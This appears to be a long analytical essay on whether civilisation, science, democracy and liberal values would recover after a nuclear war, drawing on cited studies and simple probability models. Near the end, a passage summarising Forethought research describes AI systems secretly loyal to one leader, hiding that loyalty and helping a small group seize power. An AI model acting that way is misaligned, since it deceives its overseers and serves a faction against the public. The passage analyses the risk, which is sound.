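Wood could replace some fossil fuel. About a million vehicles ran on gas made from wood or charcoal during the Second World War, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. But plantations compete with crops for land, so an economy based on charcoal would probably grow more slowly than Britain's did on coal.

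Hydropower seems more promising. Dams supply about a seventh of the world's electricity and can last for a century if people maintain them. From 1905, a Norwegian company used hydropower to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, without fossil fuel. Solar panels would also help for a few decades, although survivors could not replace them without rebuilding a very demanding industry. A country with mountains, rain and a few competent electricians could therefore skip much of the coal age, but a dry, flat country would find this harder.

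Metal would be easier to find than it was in 1750. Buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel. If 800 million people survived, there would be nearly 40 tonnes for each of them, or about 160 years of production at today's rate per person. Copper ore now averages less than 1% copper, while the wire in a scrapped motor is almost pure. Melting down old aluminium takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that ruins could probably supply raw materials that survivors could no longer mine.

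Some of this metal would rust, and some would lie under rubble or in places with dangerous fallout. A little is also lost with each reuse, so scrap would be a large starting stock that would eventually run short. By then, people would need to be able to mine poor ores again.

### People and land

A small population cannot support many specialists. If most people have to farm, few are left to make ball bearings or glass, and a factory with only a thousand customers is not worth running. The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless judged that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. England and Wales had about six million people in 1750, though they could also trade with much of the world.

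Rebuilding would be easier if survivors lived close enough together to trade. Six million people around one bay could support a steelworks, but the same number spread across 6,000 isolated valleys could not.

Population growth would eventually solve the problem. At 1% a year, 10 million people would become a billion in about 460 years. At 0.1%, which is closer to the rate for most of the farming era, it would take about 4,600 years. The difference depends largely on how many children die, so clean water and a basic understanding of germs, which would be much easier to keep than a computer industry, could bring recovery forward by thousands of years.

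Even a severe nuclear winter would be over well before then. Caesium-137, one of the main long-lived hazards in fallout, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so only about a thousandth would remain after three centuries. Carbon dioxide from past emissions would stay in the atmosphere longer and could leave survivors with a warmer climate than the one in which farming developed, even if they burned no more fossil fuel.

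Soil would be poorer without factory-made fertiliser, but farmers would have better crops than their ancestors had. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that wheat yields would fall by 48% without industrial inputs. A fall of that size would reduce today's world average from about 3.5 tonnes per hectare to about 1.8, which is still more than twice what English farmers typically harvested in the Middle Ages. But farmers would have to keep the right seed. Much of today's maize is hybrid, and seed saved from it gives a smaller and less even crop the following year.

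None of these shortages looks enough to prevent recovery by itself, but together they could slow it greatly. History gives a very rough idea of how long recovery might take from different starting points.

| What survives | Nearest precedent | Rough time to industry |
|---|---|---|
| At least one industrial country with a working government | Japan built modern industry within about 40 years of 1868 | Decades |
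| Literate farmers with scrap metal, books and some trade | About 250 years passed between Europe's first printed books and its first practical steam engines | Centuries |
| Scattered groups that have lost writing and most crafts | About 10,000 years passed between the first farms and the first factories | Thousands of years |

These precedents could mislead in either direction. Japan could buy machines and hire thousands of foreign engineers and teachers, whereas the survivors of a global war might have no such outside help. But early modern Europeans, unlike those survivors, had no scrapyards full of steel and didn't know where their experiments would lead.

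### A model of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years to find out how often a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect. Each simulated civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes.

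After a collapse, the civilisation lies dormant for a number of years, called the recovery delay, and then restarts with a share of its original resources, called the recovery fraction. In the Ouroboros scenario, it begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After a 70-year delay it restarts with 35% of its original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. It collapses again around the year 900 and restarts around 970. It is active for about 86% of the period, and the average in the team's simulations was 87%.

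If the recovery fraction is 10%, each new start lasts about 60 years and the civilisation collapses three times. At 60%, the simulation ends before the second collapse. Across the scenarios in which civilisation collapsed, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually had the largest effects, while the length of the delay had a more gradual effect. Random disasters mattered most in one scenario with especially high risks.

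Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit their stories about each future, and say they are not based on observation. Some are odd. For example, Living with the Land, which they describe as a low-impact society, uses up resources faster than any other scenario and is active for the smallest share of the time, about 38%. More importantly, every collapse in the equations ends in recovery after the delay, so the model can show how different assumptions affect the length and number of dark ages, but not whether a civilisation would recover.

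The team argues that people could raise the recovery fraction by preparing "recovery kits", collections of the knowledge needed to rebuild. Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* (2014) tries to compile this knowledge, from farming and medicine to power generation. The idea is sensible, but the simulation doesn't test it. The recovery fraction restores resources, while a separate number sets how much technology survives. That number had almost no effect on the results, because a civilisation counts as active whenever it has resources left, however primitive it is.

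Better evidence comes from archives that people have used. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, holds over a million seed samples. After scientists lost access to an important seed bank near Aleppo during Syria's civil war, they began withdrawing their duplicate seeds from Svalbard in 2015 and used them to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. The vault worked as intended, but the scientists still had colleagues, aircraft and working laboratories in other countries.

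Survivors of a global collapse might not know that an archive existed, might be unable to reach it on an Arctic island, or might not understand what they found there. Blanco and colleagues therefore distinguish preserving knowledge from passing on its meaning, which could shorten the recovery delay. They draw on research into how to warn people thousands of years from now about buried nuclear waste. One approach relies on schools and traditions to pass on a message, and another on objects that people can understand without any tradition.

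After a nuclear war, thousands of printed manuals would probably help more than one perfect archive. Every school and town hall could keep a manual on water treatment, seed saving and simple generators, where people would find it while some of them still had the skills to teach the rest. This fits Dartnell's aim of failing gracefully. *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (80000_Hours, 2025) quotes him describing this as cushioning the fall so that people don't regress too far before they start to recover. If manuals kept a region at the technological level of 1900, its descendants would not have to rebuild from the level of 1500.

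### Would science return?

People could rebuild much of the technology of 1900 by copying. To go further, or to solve problems that their ancestors never had, they would need to make discoveries again. Beckstead suggests that sustained scientific and technological progress may require four things:

- enough scientists with tacit knowledge of how to do original research
- enough talented students who are willing and able to learn it from them
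- innovators who can turn discoveries into useful technology
- institutions that support science and allow innovation.

The first two are vulnerable because original science is concentrated in a fairly small number of places. Many leading universities are in large cities in countries with nuclear weapons. A war could kill a much larger share of the world's researchers than of its people, and a few years without students would interrupt the passing of knowledge from teachers to pupils. Universities in Brazil, India, Australia or South Africa might keep teaching, provided they could still pay and feed their staff.

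Beckstead thinks a catastrophe could stall science for decades, or slow it permanently to a pre-industrial pace. During a long stall, another disaster might drive humanity extinct, or an authoritarian regime might take hold. If scientific culture never returned, people might never develop some important technologies. He still guesses that a full recovery is much more likely than not, but regards the probability as highly uncertain.

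Natural disasters would add little to the danger of a stall. Toby Ord puts their chance of causing an existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 per century, so a stall of 10,000 years would add only about a 1% chance of one. Leftover nuclear and biological weapons would probably be a greater danger, because people could still use them long after losing the ability to invent them.

To judge whether science would return, Beckstead asked historians whether the Industrial Revolution had been likely in the first place. By Beckstead's account, David Christian, who studies history on the largest scale, thought many of its details were accidental. But Christian considered some very general features, such as the eventual use of fossil fuels, practically inevitable for a species that can pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. He pointed to four parts of the world that had little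 contact with each other for most of history: Africa and Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia, and the Pacific. In his view, they developed along similar paths at different speeds. He also warned that many historians distrust claims that events were inevitable.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, disagreed. He told Beckstead that the Industrial Revolution required an unusual scientific culture, which developed in Europe. Its members experimented, questioned authority, looked for laws of nature and wanted to put their discoveries to practical use. If that culture had not arisen in Europe, he argued, no other part of the world would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

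Christian's comparison is good evidence about farming, which people invented independently in at least half a dozen places, and about cities and states. It is much weaker evidence about industry, because none of the other three regions industrialised before Europeans arrived. The Industrial Revolution began only once, but that doesn't prove it was a fluke. The first country to industrialise soon changed all the others, so we can't tell whether any of them would have industrialised on their own.

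Unlike the people Christian and Mokyr disagree about, survivors would also inherit the results of Europe's scientific culture, including germ theory, the periodic table and the knowledge that experiments work. This favours recovery even if Mokyr is right about the first industrialisation. But he was describing habits of mind, and people can keep a textbook without keeping the habit of questioning it. A society that treated its surviving books as scripture might run hospitals to a good 1950 standard for centuries without improving them.

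### More than one collapse

A rebuilt civilisation could destroy itself again, since it would eventually regain the ability to make nuclear weapons. Let c be the chance that an industrial civilisation collapses before it reaches safety, where no war or other disaster is likely to bring it down. Let r be the chance that survivors rebuild after a collapse, and S the chance of ever reaching safety.

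A civilisation can succeed without collapsing, with probability 1 − c. Or it can collapse and rebuild, with probability cr, and then have the same chance S as before. So

S = (1 − c) + crS

and therefore

S = (1 − c)/(1 − cr)

With c = 0.3 and r = 0.9, S is 0.7/0.73, or about 0.96. Just after a collapse, the survivors still have to rebuild, so their chance is rS, or about 0.86. The collapse has removed a tenth of the original chance. In this formula, the share lost is 1 − r, whatever the value of c.

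That result depends on every new civilisation having the same prospects as the last. Suppose instead that every later civilisation has a collapse risk of 0.5, because it is poorer and its rivals are more desperate. Suppose also that the chance of rebuilding falls to 0.6 after the first recovery, because each civilisation uses up more of the accessible ore and scrap. The chance that the first rebuilt civilisation or one of its successors avoids collapse is then 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.71.

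| Assumptions | Chance of safety before any collapse | Chance just after the first collapse | Share of the chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3, r = 0.9 every time | 0.96 | 0.86 | 10% |
| c = 0.7, r = 0.9 every time | 0.81 | 0.73 | 10% |
| c = 0.3, r = 0.5 every time | 0.82 | 0.41 | 50% |
| c = 0.3 and r = 0.9 at first; later c = 0.5, r = 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 28% |

Survivors are as likely to rebuild after the first collapse in the last row as in the first, but the collapse removes almost three times as much of the original chance. Asking only whether industry would return misses this difference. c could also fall if survivors remembered the war and controlled their weapons better. People founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, but the League did not prevent the Second.

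These numbers are all invented, and nobody has good data for either c or r. The formula also has no term for time, so a recovery in 50 years counts the same as one in 5,000. Every safe civilisation counts as a success under it, whatever its values.

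## Would democracy and liberal values come back?

A rebuilt civilisation could have steelworks, universities and clean water but an unelected government. Aldred's *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (2022) therefore splits recovery into two steps. Science, technology and the economy recover first, and then good political systems and values do. If the first step had a 90% chance, and the second a 60% chance once the first had happened, the chance of both would be 54%.

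Democracy here means that voters choose the government in competitive elections and incumbents who lose leave office. Liberal values include tolerance, equal rights and fairness to outsiders. A society can have one without the other, as when a village assembly votes to drive out refugees.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that a catastrophe would damage democracy and liberal values even if humanity survived it, for three reasons. First, the disaster might destroy existing democracies. Second, today's level of democracy is partly luck, and is higher than we should expect if history ran again. Third, the survivors' culture would probably be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and morally open-minded.

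In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) replies to each point. The essay dates from September 2025 and was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in March 2026. OscarD thinks democracy would quite likely survive or return and that values would end up about as good as now, but mainly argues that nobody should be confident either way.

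Some democracies would probably survive even a severe nuclear winter, and the evidence that war makes people permanently illiberal is weak. But surviving democracies would be under great strain, and a temporary loss of democracy could become permanent if a bad regime were in power when new technology allowed it to entrench itself.

### Which democracies could feed themselves

Many of the oldest democracies are in North America and Western Europe, where a large war would probably do much of its damage. But their most likely enemies are autocracies, which would suffer too. The table sorts countries using the targets in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, and studies of islands and food supply in a severe nuclear winter.

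| Position | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the 150 Tg war | United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan | Russia, China |
| Other nuclear-armed states | Israel | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Could perhaps feed themselves | Australia, New Zealand, Uruguay, Iceland, Solomon Islands, Vanuatu | None that these studies single out |
| Could do so by giving up most meat and biofuel | Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay | None that these studies single out |

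India is a debatable entry. It holds competitive elections, but the V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on how democratic they are, classes it as an electoral autocracy. According to The Wire's *India Remains an Electoral Autocracy, Slips Five Places on Liberal Democracy Index*, the institute found that 74% of the world's people live under autocracies.

Five of the seven target countries are democracies, which supports MacAskill. The difference is much smaller when measured by population. The five democracies have about 690 million people, about a third of everyone who lives in a democracy. Russia and China have about 1.56 billion, about a quarter of everyone who lives in an autocracy.

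The democracies in the south would then be better placed to avoid famine. OscarD expects Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa to do best, because they are far from the likely explosions, have long coasts and can grow a lot of food relative to their populations. OscarD bases this on answers from AI language models and on Boyd and Wilson's study of island refuges. But García Martínez and colleagues, who studied food production rather than politics, identified many of the same countries.

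About a billion people survive Xia's worst case. Australia, New Zealand, Uruguay, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay together have about 300 million people. If all of them survived, and the other 700 million survivors were split between democracies and autocracies as the world is now, a rough calculation puts the share of people living in democracies at about 48%, up from 26%. Most of that gain depends on Brazil, which has over 210 million people. If Brazilians fared no better than the rest of the world, the share would be about a third.

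In a milder nuclear winter, most people outside the war zone would survive, and most of them are not in southern democracies. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 16 Tg of soot might leave India as the most powerful intact country. Whether democracy and liberal values came back would then depend more on Indian politics than on Australia's harvest.

Counting people also leaves out the influence of strong states on weak ones. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that the number of democracies rises and falls in waves after sudden changes among the great powers. Democracy spread after the Allied victory in 1945 and the Soviet collapse, while fascism gained admirers in the 1930s as Germany recovered from the Depression faster than its democratic rivals. None of the well-fed southern democracies has nuclear weapons or an economy close to the size of America's, so they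 might preserve democracy at home but be unable to protect it elsewhere.

### Staying democratic while hungry

A democracy with enough food could still turn into a dictatorship. Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Paraguay all had military rulers in the 1970s, and Paraguay's stayed in power until 1989. Generals there have taken power during crises far smaller than the end of world trade. OscarD notes that the regions most likely to survive are unusually democratic, but that is weak evidence of how they would be governed after three years of rationing.

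Some evidence suggests that democracies can withstand crises. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament postponed elections during the war, but voters removed Winston Churchill within three months of victory in Europe. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because hungry voters can punish a government that ignores them. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on collapse, reports that democracies have generally managed recent crises better than other states.

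These cases show that elections can resume after a long emergency and that accountable governments have reasons to share food. But wartime Britain imported food from America, and the famines Sen studied were mostly failures to distribute food that existed. Neither is much evidence of how an elected government would act if it had too little food for everyone and nowhere to buy more.

If 10 million refugees reached Australia and the government never let them become citizens, more than a quarter of its residents would have no vote. The country could keep holding fair elections among its citizens while becoming much less democratic overall. Hungry citizens might well support denying refugees citizenship, so democracy would not be enough to protect liberal values.

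### How lucky is the present?

MacAskill's claim about luck concerns how often democracy would become widespread if we could restart history many times. If it nearly always did, survivors would probably restore it, but if it rarely did, the loss of existing democracies would still be serious even after industry recovered.

The world is unusually democratic by historical standards, but less so than it was a decade or two ago. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and finds that the average person's level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1978. By its measure, the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* explains that the country is now an electoral democracy, a lower category that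 requires proper elections but not such strong checks on the government.

Democracy still looks exceptionally common today by longer historical standards. In 1800 no country let most adults vote, and in 1900 New Zealand was almost alone in doing so. The recent decline supports MacAskill's view that democracy is fragile, since it happened without a catastrophe. But it also means a nuclear war would destroy less democracy now than in 2005.

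To estimate how often democracy develops independently, OscarD asked the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. About four seemed to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America and Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence, but infers that if a collapse left more than a few dozen independent states, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

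The arithmetic supports that inference if the count is right. Let p be the chance that a state develops democracy independently and n the number of separate states. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 4/74, or 5.4%, the chance is about 49% for 12 states and 86% for 36. The formula holds only if the states do not influence each other, but a conqueror could end several experiments at once. It also does not measure how long democracy would last or how far it would spread. In Athens, women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote, and Macedonia ended the democracy after less than two centuries.

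A count of four may be too low for weaker kinds of popular government. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage argues that rulers on several continents had to govern with councils or assemblies. This was most common where a ruler had no bureaucracy to measure harvests and collect taxes, and so needed people's consent. Many societies would be in that position after a collapse, so such assemblies might return quite readily. They might also fade as the state recovered, because they often lost power once rulers had officials who could tax without them. Stasavage treats modern democracy, with mass elections for distant parliaments, as a later and less common development.

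OscarD also raises, but doubts, an argument from anthropics, the study of how our being here to ask a question affects the answer. People in a world without democracies might never wonder how common democracies are, so the fact that we do may be a sign that our history is unusually democratic, which would support MacAskill's case. The argument deserves little weight, because people in many possible histories would praise their own institutions and ask how common they were.

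### Whether industry favours democracy

If industrial societies tend towards democracy, survivors could regain it without repeating the politics of ancient Greece. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more often democratic, and suggested that education, a large middle class and less desperate poverty made compromise easier. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above about $6,000 in 1985 prices. But poor dictatorships did not reliably become democracies as they grew richer, so wealth seemed to do more to sustain democracies than to create them.

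Daron Acemoglu and colleagues further weakened Lipset's case in 2008. When they followed the same countries over time instead of comparing rich countries with poor ones, rising income no longer predicted more democracy. Historical differences between countries might explain both their wealth and their politics.

The evidence suggests that industry makes democracy easier to sustain, but not inevitable. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under dictators and became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s. The Soviet Union industrialised under one-party rule, and China has become a major industrial power without allowing competitive national elections. Even South Korea and Taiwan are imperfect precedents for a world after a nuclear war, because both depended on the United States for protection and trade.

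OscarD is optimistic for a different reason. If many isolated communities survive, most could be autocracies without much effect on the distant future, as long as those that reindustrialise first and spread are democracies. OscarD cites *Why Nations Fail* for the view that open political institutions help growth. In 2019 Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years.

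That gain would help in peaceful competition, but it is small compared with the head start a region could get from an undamaged steelworks or a nearby coal seam. The estimate also comes from a period when many of the richest trading partners were democracies. After a war, a democracy surrounded by hostile autocracies might trade less and spend more on its army. But the first modern democracies arose among monarchies, so democracy can develop without friendly neighbours.

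Democracy's return could depend as much on memory as on wealth. OscarD expects people to remember the value of democracy if rebuilding takes tens or hundreds of years, but perhaps not if it takes thousands, and suggests adding moral literature to libraries prepared for survivors. The Greeks regained writing by borrowing from the Phoenicians, and later states could copy an old constitution in the same way. But a library cannot make people willing to obey a court that rules against them, which those states would also need.

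### How violence changes people

Many researchers have tested whether war makes survivors more selfish. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies and found that people exposed to violence were slightly more cooperative afterwards. The average effect was 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 53rd percentile.

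In one study, researchers surveyed more than 10,000 households in Sierra Leone three to five years after its civil war, in which 44% of respondents had lost a household member. People whose households had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. In a second study in Sierra Leone, eight years after the violence, people decided how to share rewards with an anonymous partner. Victims were less selfish by 23 percentage points towards partners from their own village, but the researchers found no comparable effect towards partners from a distant village.

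Across experiments that recorded whether the partner was from the participant's own group, Bauer and colleagues found that exposure to war raised generosity and fairness towards that group by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect towards outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

A much larger analysis, *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), is less encouraging. It combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries. People exposed to violence joined more social groups, but that effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects. They were not reliably more altruistic, more trusting of people in general or more likely to vote. They were more hostile to former enemies and more attached to their own side, with little sign that either feeling faded over time.

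The two analyses allow a rough check of MacAskill's predictions about the survivors' culture. Numbers are in standard deviations.

| Prediction | Bauer and colleagues | Barceló |
|---|---|---|
| Less cooperative | No: more generous and fair in games (+0.17 to +0.18) | No reliable change in altruism |
| Less trusting | No clear change (0 to −0.04) | No change in general trust; more trust in own group (+0.05) |
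| Less impartial | Yes: extra generosity goes mainly to own group | Yes: more hostility to enemies (+0.07), stronger group identity (+0.08) |
| Less open-minded | Not measured | No clear change in tolerance of minorities |

The evidence thus supports one of MacAskill's four predictions quite well, the loss of impartiality. This loss matters a good deal for liberal values, since people can treat their neighbours well and still deny rights to outsiders. It might also harm democracy, because Barceló finds that people exposed to violence are more inclined to vote for their own group's party.

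The damage would depend on whom survivors saw as their own group. Bauer and colleagues speculate that an attack from abroad could unite a population that already shares a national identity, whereas a civil war between ethnic groups could make it harder to build a nation. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other, people exposed to the civil war trusted others in their villages less. A nuclear war might unite a country against its attacker at first, then divide it over food.

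Both analyses also compare people who suffered more with people in the same society who suffered less, so they cannot measure changes that affect everybody, as a nuclear winter would. In the wars they cover, nearby countries remained intact and some survivors received foreign aid. The analyses also cannot show what a population would be like if violence had killed most of its cooperative members, or most of its selfish ones. OscarD suspects that ruthless people would have an advantage while there was still food to loot, but that communities able to work together would do better over several years. This is plausible, though members of such a community could cooperate with each other and still be brutal to strangers.

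*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It uses a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control exposed some men to armed conflict. Those men were little more active in social or political life than the others. They were more opposed to peaceful ways of ending conflict, more hostile to minorities and more right-wing. Soldiers fighting an insurgency may react differently from civilians who lose their homes, but the result is another reason not to expect war to improve people.

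### Fear and strong leaders

People who feel threatened may also want a ruler who promises order. *Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026) tested this in 84,677 people. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* reports that, in every region of the world, people who felt threatened by things such as crime and poverty were more likely to want authoritarian leaders. The link was stronger among conservatives and in Western countries.

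Such surveys cannot show that threat causes the preference. *Actual threat, perceived threat, and authoritarianism* proposes that people with authoritarian views tend to overestimate the dangers around them. If so, their views partly explain why they feel threatened. *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020) examined six kinds of threat, including economic hardship, violence and surveillance, in 56 countries, and found that the link with political views varied by the kind of threat. Researchers also disagree about whose views change. *What Are You Afraid of?* notes that some studies find people with authoritarian leanings becoming less liberal under threat, while others find the change among people who had been the most libertarian.

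Barceló, meanwhile, finds no systematic effect of wartime violence on authoritarian attitudes. Timing may explain part of the difference. Half of Barceló's studies measured attitudes between 4 and 22 years after the violence, when the danger had often passed, whereas the surveys asked people about threats they felt at the time. If so, a nuclear war could make voters favour a dictator during the famine without permanently changing their political beliefs, though the dictator could remain in power long after they stopped being supportive.

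The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered a reason to expect liberal values to return with prosperity. Drawing on decades of international surveys, he argued that people who grow up poor and insecure put survival and order first, while those who grow up safe care more about freedom and tolerance. On this theory, the first generations after a war would be less liberal than their grandparents, but their descendants could become liberal again once food and safety were reliable. The theory fits rich Western countries well but fits the Gulf monarchies less well, since they became rich without becoming very liberal.

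Some moral changes may be harder to repeat than rising tolerance. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Britain spread abolition partly by naval force and diplomatic pressure, so it mattered which country was powerful. Survivors would still inherit the idea that slavery is wrong, and OscarD expects such ideas to keep values from falling all the way back to the historical average. As OscarD points out, every culture tends to admire its own values, so people today should be a little suspicious of their belief that any change would be for the worse. But that gives them little reason to doubt that abolishing slavery was an improvement.

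MacAskill considers whether survivors would treat a nuclear war as a warning and develop dangerous technologies more slowly. According to OscarD, both writers expect this effect to be small, and it could be reversed if states trusted each other less than before the war.

### From a temporary loss to a permanent one

Democracies and autocracies have both collapsed many times. If that continued after a war, the war's effect on institutions would gradually disappear. Suppose that either democracies or autocracies lead the world at any time. Let r be the yearly chance that democracies regain the lead after losing it, and f the yearly chance that they lose it again. If a war lowers the chance of a democratic world by some amount, the gap that remains after T years is

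remaining gap = initial gap × (1 − r − f)ᵀ

Suppose an undemocratic world has a 1% chance each year of becoming democratic, a democratic world has the same chance of becoming undemocratic, and a war lowers the chance of a democratic world from 50% to 10%. The gap is 40 percentage points at first, about 18 points after 40 years and less than half a point after 250. These values are invented, but the gap eventually closes for any constant yearly chances above zero. The loss would be permanent only if something stopped regimes from changing or permanently lowered the chance of democracy returning, as the complete loss of democratic ideas might.

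In a comment on OscarD's essay, David Denkenberger of ALLFED named two ways this could happen. The world might become more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which could be permanent. Or temporarily worse values could influence the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people, and then become locked in.

Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died without a capable heir, when officers or crowds turned against him, or when a foreign power defeated him. A single world regime would have no foreign enemies, but it would still depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. AI could remove that dependence. In an analysis summarised by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law, might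 hide such a loyalty, or might give a few people exclusive access to superior strategy, weapons and cyberattack capabilities. MacAskill argues that AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, so a ruler's laws might still bind people after his death.

A nuclear war would not necessarily make a world regime more likely. It could leave hundreds of small states that nobody had the ships or aircraft to conquer, which would be a good defence against global rule while it lasted. The danger would be greater if one autocracy survived with its army and industry intact while all its rivals starved. In his 2015 essay for GiveWell, Beckstead worries about an authoritarian state having as much influence as the United States had at the time. He adds that a more global culture could make it easier for one set of values to dominate everywhere.

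The route through AI values would not need a world dictator, because the builders of an AGI could give it the prejudices of a harsh postwar society without intending lasting harm. Forethought distinguishes between an AI with somewhat mistaken moral views, which would probably try to preserve them, and one with a reasonably good method of moral reasoning, which might correct its own mistakes. A society that had become less open to moral argument would be less likely to build the second kind. MacAskill doubts that companies would build it even today, because they want their products to make predictable and uncontroversial judgements.

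Both routes make the timing of recovery important. In the example above, the gap would still be 18 points if AGI arrived 40 years after the war, and AGI could make it permanent. After 250 years, there would be almost no gap left. A slow recovery could therefore be safer for institutions than a fast one, provided that people did not forget democracy in the meantime. OscarD's scenario, in which a country falling behind in the race to build superhuman AI starts the war, could well lead to a fast recovery. If some of the software, chips and engineers survived, people might resume the work while emergency governments were still in power.

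Forethought proposes that important new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. The proposal is meant for the arrival of AGI, but governments could apply the same rule to emergency powers after a war. It would work only if the ruler did not control the renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then, parliament consisted of Nazis and guests they had chosen, and it renewed the act.

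## Could a war that humanity survives matter as much as extinction?

A permanent dictatorship that took power after a nuclear war would harm every later generation, even though humanity had survived. Yet people who care most about the distant future have often treated a war that humanity survives as a secondary danger, because survivors might recover, while extinction would end human history.

A war that humanity survives could still matter about as much as extinction, because it is so much more likely. If it is 100 times as likely, it has to destroy only 1% of the long-run future's expected value to matter as much. Reasonable assumptions can put the loss above or below 1%, though those that put it above are slightly easier to find.

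### Why extinction seemed to come first

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is far bigger.

Parfit's reason is the amount of history still to come. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion. If all that time were a single day, the 5,000 years since the first cities would have taken less than half a second, and extinction would mean losing the rest of the day. He expects agreement both from utilitarians, who care about total happiness, and from people who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements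 in these areas may lie ahead.

Parfit ranks the wars by how bad each would be, without considering how likely each is. He also assumes that the surviving 1%, about 80 million people at today's population, could go on to have roughly the future humanity would have had without the war.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, turned a similar thought into a rule called "maxipok". Under this rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi recall that Bostrom made reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for one kind of utilitarian.

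Taken literally, the rule covers survivable wars that lead to permanent collapse, since these are existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have had consequences lasting enough to count. A survivable war becomes secondary only if survivors would almost always recover, with much the same prospects as before. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came close to this view when he contrasted a full existential catastrophe with a "merely billions dead" one. He argued that enough people would survive in stocked bunkers to preserve the species. But it would be much harder for them to preserve its prospects.

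### Beckstead's reply

Nick Beckstead wrote a 2015 essay for GiveWell partly to explain why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, worked on disasters that would leave most people alive. He separates "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions, from "level 2" events, which cause extinction. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that the long-run future matters most.

Beckstead argues that, for almost every danger except advanced AI, disasters that humanity survives (level 1 events) are much more likely than disasters that cause extinction (level 2 events). He thinks civilisation would probably recover fully from a level 1 event, but there is some chance that it would not. Multiplying the greater likelihood of level 1 events by that chance, he guesses that they threaten humanity's potential about as much as extinction does.

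Beckstead compares civilisation to a sapling tended by someone with hardly any experience of saplings. That person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches, even if it clearly survived. Historians disagree about what caused the progress of the last few centuries, so nobody knows how large a shock would stop it. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed about 5% of humanity or less. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress began. When a reader objected that the plague had helped the survivors, Beckstead answered that this is weak evidence of how a similar shock would affect a society already changing fast.

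The sapling analogy is a good reason to doubt that recovery is guaranteed, but a weaker reason to expect harm, because someone who knows nothing about saplings can't rule out that pruning helps them either. Beckstead therefore needs more specific ways in which a war could spoil the future, such as a stall in science or an authoritarian regime. Another is extinction at a later date. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. If a catastrophe made states more violent but technology kept advancing, a later programme of that kind might kill everyone.

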